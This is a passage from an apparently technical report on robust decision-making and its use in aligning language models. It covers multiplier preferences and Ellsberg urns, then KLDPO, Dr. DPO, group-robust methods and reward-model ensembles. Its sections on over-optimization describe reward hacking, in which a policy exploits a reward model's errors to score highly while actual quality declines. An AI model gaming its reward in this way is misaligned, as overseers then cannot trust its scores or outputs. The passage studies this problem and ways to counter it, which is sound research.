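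The method depends on knowing which odds the player regards as settled. Ellsberg also described a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If each colour is a state of the world, this pattern breaks the sure-thing principle, because adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference. Multiplier preferences cannot produce that reversal. They can produce it if the state is the unknown ratio and the draw from the urn is a wheel with known odds. The same choices can therefore count for or against the theory, depending on which uncertainties the analyst assigns to the race and which to the wheel.

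### Doubting the models or the weights on them

Hansen and Sargent give someone with several models one penalty for distorting the models and another for shifting the weights on them. These reduce to a single KL penalty if they are equal, and Hashidate (2026) proves in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* that they do so only if they are equal. When they are equal, the value of an option is the ordinary multiplier value under the weighted average of the models, so disagreement among the models matters only if it changes that average.

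Suppose a player thinks Urn I is equally likely to contain 30 or 70 percent red balls and that Urn II contains 50 percent, but is not certain even of Urn II's odds. An adversary faces a penalty of λ per nat for distorting a model and ξ per nat for shifting the weights on the models. A bet on red pays 10. If λ and ξ are both 5, Hashidate's formula gives 2.83 for both urns, and Ellsberg's pattern disappears although the player is averse to ambiguity. If ξ falls to 2, Urn I is worth only 2.51. If ξ rises to 20, Urn I is worth 3.01 and the player prefers it. A preference between these urns therefore shows whether the player doubts the models or the weights more, while an indifferent player may doubt both strongly or neither.

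An observer who assumes a single multiplier will estimate a blend of λ and ξ. For small stakes, Hashidate shows that the apparent multiplier θ′ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\theta'}=\frac{1-R}{\lambda}+\frac{R}{\xi}$$

where R is the share of the payoff's variance that comes from the models disagreeing about its mean. In Hashidate's example, an investor has two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year and disagree on the chances of a boom and a crash. With λ = 1 and ξ = 3, the investor values a claim on a normal year as if θ were 1, and a claim on a boom as if it were about 1.06. No single multiplier fits both claims. The difference lets an observer recover λ and ξ, but only one who knows which forecasts the investor has in mind and how much weight each gets.

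### A doubtful saver and a patient one

Fear of model error can also look like patience. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) shows this, and Hansen and Sargent restate the result with numbers based on postwar American data. A consumer has an uncertain income, quadratic utility and a discount factor of 0.9971 per quarter, so consumption a quarter from now counts 0.29 percent less than consumption today. The interest rate exactly offsets this discounting, and a consumer with no doubts about the model therefore plans for level consumption.

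If a consumer doubts their model of income, they forecast income with a distribution slanted towards bad news and save more as a precaution. If the model is right, their consumption tends to rise over time. In one example with a given amount of doubt, the gap between actual consumption and the level that would fully satisfy the consumer shrinks by an average of 0.24 percent a quarter. A consumer with no doubts and a discount factor of 0.9995 follows exactly the same path, including the same response to every shock.

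Ordinary precautionary saving doesn't explain why the doubtful consumer saves more, because it requires a kind of curvature that quadratic utility lacks. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* makes this point and explains why some accounts compare robustness to impatience instead. To save the same amount as a consumer without doubts, a doubtful consumer must be less patient, so that impatience cancels the extra saving. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends this result to an economy of consumers who disagree about the model behind their incomes but behave identically.

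The doubtful saver and the patient one value risky assets differently. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a QuantEcon lecture on the 1999 paper, derives the difference. The doubtful saver multiplies the usual value of a payoff in each outcome by the likelihood ratio between the worst-case distribution and the reference model. This raises the market price of risk, the largest extra expected return available per unit of standard deviation. If the worst case moves the mean of the shocks by 10 percent of a standard deviation, the market price of risk rises by about 0.10. A fear of model error that is too small to detect easily in income data can still have a visible effect on asset prices.

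Economists can therefore use asset prices to tell doubt from patience, but not from risk aversion. A consumer with risk-sensitive preferences, who trusts the model and dislikes variation in future utility, applies exactly the same multiplying factor as one who doubts the model. Even an economist who knew the worst-case distribution exactly could not recover both the reference model and the preference parameters from it, as Christensen (2019) proves for a general class of such problems in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*. Economists get around this by assuming that they can estimate the consumer's reference model separately, for instance from past data.

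### Which choices would show a model's reasons

Similar limits apply to inferring a trained system's values from its recommendations. In the earlier database example, 5 of 100 past upgrades failed. A full upgrade saves 40 hours or loses 100, and a partial one saves 20 hours for certain. A system might recommend the partial upgrade for any of four reasons:

- It has a gloomy belief. It puts the failure rate at 20 percent, so the full upgrade saves 12 hours on average.
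- It dislikes variability. It trusts the 5 percent figure but has the utility function −e^(−h/50), where h is the hours saved, and values the full upgrade at a sure 11.4 hours.
- It doubts its model. It counts hours at face value and has multiplier preferences with θ = 50, which also gives 11.4 hours.
- It doubts which model is right. It thinks the failure rate is either 5 or 20 percent and goes by the worse figure, which gives 12 hours.

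Asking more questions about similar upgrades would do little to distinguish these reasons, and could never distinguish the second from the third. The table shows three other tests. In one, a random number generator makes the full upgrade fail with a probability of exactly 5 percent. In another, the system chooses between a guaranteed hour and a bet that yields 10 hours if somebody else's upgrade fails. In the last, the system repeats the original choice after seeing another 10,000 upgrades, of which 500 failed.

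| Reason | Known 5 percent risk | Bet on a failure | After 10,000 more upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy belief | Full upgrade | Takes the bet | Full upgrade, if it learns from data |
| Dislike of variability | Partial upgrade | Takes the sure hour | Partial upgrade |
| Doubt about its model | Full upgrade | Takes the sure hour | Partial upgrade |
| Doubt about which model | Full upgrade | Takes the sure hour | Full upgrade |

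The bet that the upgrade will fail identifies the gloomy system, which values it at 2 hours because its belief about the upgrade doesn't change when the bet switches from success to failure. The other three systems value the bet at half an hour or slightly less, because for them a successful upgrade is now the worst outcome.

The reason for a language model's caution matters because people ask it about dice, insurance tables and untried projects, sometimes in the same conversation. When the odds are beyond dispute, a model that doubts its own estimates will still recommend good gambles, while a model that dislikes variability will advise against them. If a model never met odds that it accepted as certain, multiplier preferences and a dislike of variability would always lead to the same choices, and whether to call its caution a belief or a value would be only a matter of words.

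A system's response to new evidence does not reliably show whether it fears model error or is simply risk averse. Hashidate proves that doubt about which model is right fades with enough data, provided the true model is among those the decision maker considers possible. But doubt about the model itself need not fade, because the formula for multiplier preferences does not tie θ to the number of observations. After 10,000 more upgrades, a system with θ fixed at 50 still values the full upgrade at 11.4 hours. It would respond to the evidence only if its designer had made θ grow with the data. A system that ignores new evidence might therefore dislike variability or have a fixed amount of doubt about its model, and only a choice with known odds would show which.

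Tests of this kind usually give a language model the odds in the prompt, and the model may not treat those odds as accurate. A model that treats both its own estimates and the generator's stated 5 percent setting as unreliable would choose the partial upgrade and appear averse to variability. The tester could check for this by letting the model inspect the generator's code and run it a few thousand times before choosing.

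## What does a worst case over the preference data teach a model?

A model that always recommends the partial upgrade may have learned to do so from its training comparisons. A developer can change what a model learns from the same comparisons by giving some of them more weight. KLDPO, the version of DPO that Xu and colleagues built around a KL ball, gives more weight to the comparisons the policy predicts badly. These may favour bold replies as easily as cautious ones.

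### From comparisons to weights

Xu and colleagues begin with how a comparison arises. A prompt x comes from the distribution μ of things people ask. The reference policy writes two replies independently, and an annotator picks the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability. If the first reply wins, the probability of the whole case is

$$P_0=\mu(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

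The KL ball surrounds this joint distribution, so a single limit covers the adversary's changes to prompts, replies and labels. If a tenth of the prompts were medical and the policy did badly on them, the adversary could use the 0.154 nats that tripled the dissenters' share in the disputed pair to triple the medical share instead, without changing any labels.

A real dataset limits the adversary's options because most comparisons appear in it once, with one label. The adversary can give a comparison more or less weight, but it cannot reverse the label or add a reply that nobody collected. KLDPO therefore does not help people whose views are missing from the data.

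The worst-case distribution has the exponential form derived earlier. A loss is a negative utility, so the weight of a comparison with loss ℓ is proportional to e^(ℓ/θ). For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the DPO loss of every comparison under the current policy.
2. It subtracts the batch's average loss from each, divides by θ and takes the exponential.
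3. It scales the results so that they sum to one.
4. It multiplies each loss by its weight, adds them up and adjusts the policy to reduce the total.

If three comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0, for example, and θ is 1, their weights are 11.5, 19.0 and 69.5 percent.

The theory uses a ball with a fixed radius, but the algorithm fixes θ instead, so in practice KLDPO is closer to multiplier preferences. When the losses in a batch become more alike, so do the weights, whereas an adversary with a fixed radius would still use the full radius. The weights also sum to one within each batch (128 comparisons for the Llama models), so a batch of easy comparisons has as much total weight as a batch of hard ones.

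### Where the weights lead

In the disputed pair, 90 percent of annotators prefer the first reply. Let p be the probability of that preference, computed from the policy with the DPO formula. The ordinary loss is lowest when p is 90 percent. With θ = 1, KLDPO minimises the logarithm of 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 75 percent. At that point the adversary has raised the dissenters' share from 10 to 25 percent, so p matches the share of the worst-case population that prefers the first reply.

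In general, if a share a of annotators prefer the first reply, the best policy under KLDPO satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{\theta/(1+\theta)}$$

If the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, this holds for all pairs at once, because the expected value of e^(ℓ/θ) is a sum with separate terms for each pair. The exponent on the odds lies between zero and one, so KLDPO moves every preference towards even odds and never reverses one.

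DPO sets the logarithm of these odds equal to β times the policy's shift away from the reference policy. Halving the logarithm, as θ = 1 does, therefore has the same effect as doubling β. For a flexible policy and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy under KLDPO is the best policy under ordinary DPO with β multiplied by 1 + 1/θ. In this idealised case, guarding against the worst preference data only keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. KLDPO leaves more refusals in place if the reference policy refuses often and the annotators preferred answers, and more answers in place if the reference policy answers freely and the annotators preferred refusals.

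The effect on what users see may be small. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives both replies in the disputed pair equal probability. The best policy under DPO makes the majority's reply about 3.5 billion times as likely as the other, and the best policy under KLDPO makes it 59,049 times as likely. Either model would almost always give the majority's reply.

A less flexible policy has to trade some comparisons off against others. Suppose it can only learn one level of hedging for all medical prompts, and annotators preferred the plain reply in 80 of 100 comparisons. KLDPO with θ = 1 lowers the implied preference for plain replies from 80 to 67 percent, which makes the model hedge more. If annotators had instead preferred the hedged reply in 80 comparisons, KLDPO would lower the implied preference for hedging by the same amount, so the model would hedge less.

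### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO alongside Wasserstein DPO (WDPO). Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so this adversary can turn a comparison into a similar one that is not in the data. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty for comparisons whose loss would change sharply if the text changed slightly. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the researchers measure this sensitivity on the vectors that represent tokens inside the model.

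Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A classifier scored each text for emotions, and these scores served as rewards. The training preferences came from a mixture of 90 percent fear and 10 percent anger, and the evaluation then raised the share of anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and much worse as the share of anger rose, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and scored higher than DPO under the shift. Sahu and Wells (2026) repeated the experiment in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* and found that the two methods improved on DPO only modestly.

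A policy that has moved less towards fear should lose less when anger starts to count, so KLDPO may have helped here by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, as a larger β would. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method in this experiment, so the results don't show whether ordinary DPO with a larger β would have done as well.

The second experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores replies on 19 objectives. Each training set gave equal weight to two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. The evaluation used five objectives, three of which were not used in training. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five for each of three training pairs.

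The third experiment used Llama models of three sizes. For each prompt, the model wrote ten replies, and the ones with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores became the training pair. The table shows results on six standard tests, where 1 is a perfect score. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, MUSR tests reasoning about long stories, and the others cover general reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level science and broad knowledge.

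| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO (θ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO (θ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (θ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

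KLDPO greatly improved instruction following at every size and mathematics in the two larger models. It lowered the MUSR score at every size, most of all for the 8B model, which fell from 0.44 to 0.36 with θ = 0.01 and to 0.34 with θ = 0.005. With θ = 0.01, nearly all of the drop came from two of the test's three parts. The score for tracking where objects are fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and the score for assigning people to teams fell from 0.35 to 0.28. The score for murder mysteries fell only from 0.56 to 0.54.

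The table has no scores for the Llama models before preference training, so KLDPO may have taught the 8B model some mathematics, or it may only have avoided damage that DPO caused. The tests also have right answers, so a better score is not direct evidence that a model copes with users who have different preferences. Since the labels in all three experiments came from reward models, the shifts were changes in a formula, not differences between real groups of people.

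None of the experiments, including the 39 leaderboard subtasks in the appendix, measures refusals, hedging or attitudes to risk, so they don't show whether KLDPO makes a model cautious, pessimistic or evasive.

### A best case under the same name

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also put a KL ball around the comparisons and call their method distributionally robust. Their concern is mislabelled data, in which the label marks the wrong reply as the winner. The method is called Dr. DPO, and its loss differs from that of KLDPO by two minus signs:

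$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDPO}}=\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\theta}\big]\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\theta}\big]$$

The Dr. DPO formula is the multiplier value with the loss in place of the utility. Because a low loss is good, whereas a low utility is bad, the distribution behind this value is a best case. Wu and colleagues derive the formula by maximising the log-likelihood of the labels, which is the negative of the loss, over the ball.

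The table compares the methods on the same three comparisons, with θ = 1. The share of the update also reflects DPO's gradient, which is proportional to 1 − p and therefore larger for badly predicted pairs. Here p is now the probability that the policy implies for the annotator's actual choice. The three comparisons are otherwise alike.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
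| Implied probability of the label | 82% | 50% | 14% |
| Weight in DPO | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Weight in KLDPO | 11.5% | 19.0% | 69.5% |
| Weight in Dr. DPO | 56.4% | 34.2% | 9.3% |
| Share of the update in DPO | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Share of the update in KLDPO | 3% | 13% | 84% |
| Share of the update in Dr. DPO | 29% | 48% | 23% |

Only KLDPO is averse to ambiguity. It gives the three comparisons a loss of 1.26, above their average of 0.97, while Dr. DPO gives them a loss of 0.73, below the average. With θ = 1, a comparison's influence under Dr. DPO is proportional to p(1 − p). This influence is greatest when the policy assigns the label a probability of 0.5, and it shrinks as that probability falls towards zero.

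Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two comparisons that have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With θ = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the comparison with the lower loss, which reduces the summed loss from 1.1 to 0.2. They describe the result as a worst-case distribution, although a worst case would raise the summed loss.

In the disputed pair, Dr. DPO strengthens the majority preference. With θ = 2, the implied preference for the first reply rises from 90 to 98.8 percent, and at θ = 1 or below it goes to 100 percent. For θ above 1, this is the same as multiplying β by 1 − 1/θ, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

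Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 dialogues, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They randomly reversed some training labels and measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the annotators. With no reversed labels, DPO agreed with the annotators on 63.6 percent of pairs and Dr. DPO on 66.2 percent. With 40 percent reversed, the figures were 55.2 and 58.8 percent.

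GPT-4 also compared the models' replies with the ones annotators had chosen. Reversing 40 percent of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 54.4 to 49.0 percent but raised Dr. DPO's from 56.7 to 61.7 percent. Ignoring bad labels could keep Dr. DPO's win rate steady but wouldn't explain the increase, so the size of its advantage over DPO is doubtful.

They also argue that ordinary DPO is already robust to poor text in the reference policy, because it looks for the highest reward within a limited divergence of that policy. This too is a search for the best distribution in a ball. Their practical advice holds whether or not DPO is called robust. When they trained the reference policy on worse text, smaller values of β worked better, presumably because there was more to gain from moving away from it.

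### Minority views and wrong labels

A high loss shows that the policy and the label disagree, but not which is wrong. KLDPO is the better choice if the dissenters in the disputed pair come from a region that will account for 30 percent of users, but Dr. DPO is better if they clicked the wrong button. The data look the same in both cases. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists systematically wrong labels among the limits of robust DPO, along with a possible loss of average utility. To find out which problem they have, developers could ask some annotators to judge the same pair again a week later, since people tend to repeat their opinions more reliably than their mistakes.

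The choice between the methods can also affect how a model handles dangerous requests. Suppose a few comparisons contain a chemistry question that looks harmless, but the annotators recognised the danger and preferred a refusal. A policy that has learned to answer such questions will predict these labels badly. KLDPO gives them extra weight, which makes the model more cautious, while Dr. DPO treats them much like errors. The same extra weight makes the model less evasive if the policy has learned to refuse anything that sounds violent and a few annotators preferred a plain answer about killing a Linux process.

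### Adversaries that work with groups

Both methods let the adversary single out individual comparisons. Group-robust preference optimization, which Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead uses comparisons that developers have already sorted into groups, for instance by the annotators' country. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method calculates a DPO loss for each group and trains against the worst-case weighting of the groups. The adversary can only raise the weight of a whole group, so a single mislabelled comparison gains little influence.

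The size of a group no longer matters. If the dissenters on the disputed pair form one group and everyone else forms another, the best implied preference is 50 percent, because any other value gives one of the groups a higher loss. KLDPO reaches that result only as θ approaches zero. A group whose members contradict one another may dominate the training, because its loss is high under any policy.

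MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in the same year, does not need the groups to be defined in advance. It sorts annotators into groups while learning a reward model for each group, and then trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. Suppose one reply scores 10 with a group of 90 percent and 2 with the other 10 percent, and a second reply scores 6 with both. The first has the higher average, 9.2 against 6, but MaxMin-RLHF ranks the second higher because its lowest group score is 6 rather than 2. The method therefore favours compromise replies, which may or may not be hedged.

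### Fresh replies and parts of replies

More recent methods apply the adversary to text that the model writes during training. In Sahu and Wells's DRO-REBEL, the policy writes two replies to each prompt in every round, and a reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the policy so that the change in the replies' relative log-probability matches the difference in their scores, up to a scale factor. The loss is the squared error in this match, and the adversary gives more weight to the pairs with the largest errors.

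DRO-REBEL uses a squared error, which penalises a policy for favouring the better reply too strongly as well as too weakly. If the errors in the reward scores are symmetrical and the policy is flexible enough, the KL version of DRO-REBEL has the same optimum as the version without an adversary. Unlike the worst case in KLDPO, this one therefore does not hold the policy near its starting point. Whether a worst case over the data has that effect depends on the loss function.

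Sahu and Wells trained Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on Anthropic's dialogues. They counted how often training had widened the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected reply. For the 8B model, this happened in 72.9 percent of cases with DPO, 75.4 with KLDPO, 75.0 with their method without an adversary and 77.3 with a KL adversary. Changing the loss function, without an adversary, therefore improved on DPO about as much as making DPO robust with KLDPO did.

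Xu and colleagues proved an error bound for KLDPO that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells point out a missing step in the earlier proofs, which apply a result about a fixed policy to a policy that depends on the data. They prove the faster rate for the KL and Wasserstein versions of their own method and conjecture that a similar analysis would work for DPO.

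Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the adversary to parts of a reply. They split each reply into at most eight spans, at points where the model gave its own next token a probability below 5 percent. The adversary gives more weight to the spans with the highest losses, keeping the weights within a KL ball or a chi-squared ball. Unlike KLDPO, the KL version keeps the radius fixed and recalculates θ for every batch.

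At the start of each update, the loss here is the negative of the span's average advantage, not a prediction error. The advantage estimates how much better the model's tokens were than its usual choices at those points. Suppose one way of continuing a proof has an advantage of +1 half the time and −1 the other half. In ordinary training these cancel, so the continuation becomes neither more nor less likely on average. With θ = 1, the bad outcomes count 7.4 times as much as the good ones, so training makes the continuation less likely. This kind of worst case does reward caution, because it favours less variable outcomes. The effect is mild at the radius of 0.01 nats that Jin and colleagues used, though, since a span whose loss is one standard deviation above the average gains only about 14 percent in weight.

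Jin and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test for caution. In single training runs, an 8B Llama model trained with the KL version scored 77.3 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 73.2 percent for the same method without an adversary. Its score on graduate-level science stayed at 26.3 percent. An 8B Qwen model improved from 37.8 to 40.5 percent on one coding test and fell from 87.8 to 85.4 percent on another. Jin and colleagues note that their method offers no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

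### Two limits known from classifiers

Researchers found limits to worst-case training in image and text classifiers before others applied it to preferences. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied balls based on the KL divergence and related measures. They proved that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is often the one with the lowest ordinary error rate. For example, with a ball of 0.154 nats, an ordinary error rate of 10 percent becomes a worst-case rate of 30 percent, and 20 percent becomes about 45 percent, so the better classifier still has the lower error rate. They recommended restricting the adversary to plausible kinds of shift, as the group methods do.

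KLDPO cannot reverse a majority in the disputed pair, which is the same result in another setting. The result matters somewhat less for a language model because the model samples its replies, so weakening a preference can change how often a reply appears even if the ranking of the replies stays the same.

The second limit applies to networks large enough to fit every training example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that such networks gained little from worst-case training over groups. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, reweighting the groups can barely raise the total loss. If the three losses in the earlier example fall to 0.002, 0.007 and 0.020 and θ stays at 1, the KLDPO weights are 33.1, 33.2 and 33.7 percent. In the paper's experiments, strong regularisation or early stopping restored the benefit and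 raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) then proved that, for linear models and very wide networks, many reweighting methods reach the same solution as ordinary training if training continues for long enough.

Preference training often stops well before that point. Xu and colleagues trained KLDPO for only two passes through the data in the leaderboard experiment, because DPO did best with early stopping. DRO-REBEL and the token-level method generate new replies in every round, so the model never finishes fitting a fixed dataset. The weights are more likely to even out if a developer runs KLDPO for many passes over a small set of comparisons. The developer could check for this by logging how unequal the weights are at the end of training.

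## What does a worst case over the reward teach a model?

A developer who uses RLHF can let an adversary change the reward model's scores instead of the comparisons used to train it. Some versions of this favour replies whose scores are reliable, and others favour replies that the language model already tended to write. Neither kind of reply has to be cautious. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is equivalent to an adversary of the second kind.

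### Over-optimization

A reply can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training reinforces both kinds of reply alike, so optimizing harder for high scores produces more overrated replies. Researchers call this exploitation of the reward model's errors reward hacking. They call the resulting decline in actual quality over-optimization.

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. The model writes n replies to a prompt, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on school mathematics problems, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

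Most replies have no answer key, and paying people to judge every reply during training would cost too much. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton proposed using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model, the policy trains on the proxy's scores, and the gold model then scores the policy's replies. Much of the evidence on over-optimization comes from experiments of this kind, where "actual quality" means the gold model's score.

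### An adversary for every reply

Hahami and colleagues in effect apply multiplier preferences to each reply separately. The reply takes the place of the coin bet, and its distribution p of possible scores takes the place of the payouts, so the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\theta}\big]$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. If θ is 1, the average of e^(−r) is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.652, and the adjusted reward is −ln 0.652 = 0.43. The adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20 to 83 percent.

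If all ten models score a second reply to the same prompt at 1, its adjusted reward is 1 for any θ, because the adversary can lower the reward only where the models disagree. When the reference policy gives the two replies equal probability and β is 1, the disputed reply gets 60 percent of their combined probability after training on the mean, but 36 percent after training on the adjusted reward. The agreed reply could be a plain answer to a familiar question, or a stock refusal that every model scores the same.

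If the possible scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes simpler. Multiplying a bell curve by the adversary's weights, e^(−r/θ), moves it down by σ²/θ without changing its shape. The penalty for the divergence, which is σ²/(2θ), gives half of that back, so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta}$$

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had already tested three similar ways of combining reward models: the mean of the scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the adjusted reward equals the mean when θ is infinite and approaches the lowest score as θ goes to zero. The third rule is the bell-curve formula with λ = 1/(2θ). The variance in the example is 1.44.

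| θ | Weight on the two low scores | Adjusted reward | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 20% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 99% | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | Almost 100% | −0.68 | −2.20 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 100% | Approaching −1 | Falls without limit |

Below θ = 0.3, the shortcut in the last column values the reply at less than −1. That is lower than any of the ten scores, so no distribution over them could have an average that low. At moderate values of θ, the shortcut's value is too high instead, because the two low scores are much further from the mean than the eight high ones.

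Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for ensembles of the usual three to ten models. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent, and finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how much the choice matters in training.

### Uncertainty as a bonus

Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule that rewards uncertainty. It shifts the scores so that the highest possible score is zero, then treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a reply with score r succeeds. A developer who is unsure of the score averages this probability over p, then updates the reference policy by Bayes' rule as if the reply had succeeded. The resulting reward is β ln E[e^(r/β)]. For the disputed reply with β = 1, it is 1.79, above the mean of 1.4. For a bell curve, it is μ + σ²/(2β). This best-case formula differs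 from the worst-case one by two minus signs, as is also true of KLDPO and Dr. DPO.

The bonus comes from assuming that the probability of success grows exponentially with the score, which gives a lot of weight to a small chance of a very high score. A Bayesian need not share this optimism. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who maximises its average over p uses the mean reward.

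The three rules are easy to compare when θ equals β, as Hahami and colleagues assume. Used alone, each reward model would multiply a reply's reference probability by e^(r/β), before rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with β = 1, the multiplier is 7.39 for eight of the models and 0.37 for the other two. The pessimistic rule uses the harmonic mean of the ten multipliers, which is 1.53. The mean score gives their geometric mean, 4.06, and the optimistic rule gives their arithmetic mean, 5.98.

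### Ensembles in practice

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters on ensembles of five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not lead to over-optimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. By the end, all three performed up to 30 percent better than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to 75 percent better with noisy ones.

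The researchers also trained the policy with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In those runs, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

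Pessimism about scores can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point, because the developer needs a smaller KL penalty. The ensemble lowers the reward for particular suspicious replies, whereas a large KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, good or bad.

One practical drawback of ensembles is that they require running several reward models. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for a measure of uncertainty that a developer can add to a single trained reward model.

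The other drawback comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which determines only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Suppose reward model A scores two replies 3 and 1, and reward model B scores them 0 and 1. The replies' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so a worst-case rule prefers the second. If B's scores for this prompt were all 5 points higher, B would predict exactly the same preferences, but the lowest scores would be 3 and 1, and the rule would prefer the first reply. A pessimistic rule may therefore penalise some disagreement that comes only from such arbitrary shifts, unless the developer first puts the models on a common scale.

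Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty with a small network instead of an ensemble. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal features on answers the language model typically writes. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the score. With this penalty, accuracy on the school mathematics problems peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512 answers.

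They call their method caution, but it favours typical answers, which need not be cautious in this report's sense. They also tried choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model. With 512 answers to choose from on the harder reasoning tasks, this gave 22.1 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the reward score with the penalty and 1.7 percent for the reward score alone. The reward model made the results worse on those tasks, and most of the benefit came from staying close to what the language model usually writes.

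### The adversary inside the KL penalty

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also keeps a policy close to what it usually writes, and training with it amounts to optimizing for the worst case over a set of rewards an adversary could choose. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) proved an early version of this for training that rewards randomness in the policy. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended it to a broad class of penalties. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derived which rewards the adversary can choose.

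For a fixed policy π, let the adversary subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each reply y. A negative Δ(y) raises the reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the limit on the adversary is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1$$

The adversary wants the largest possible average loss, which is the sum of π(y)Δ(y) over all replies. With a multiplier κ on the limit, setting the derivative for each reply to zero gives

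$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\kappa}{\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$$

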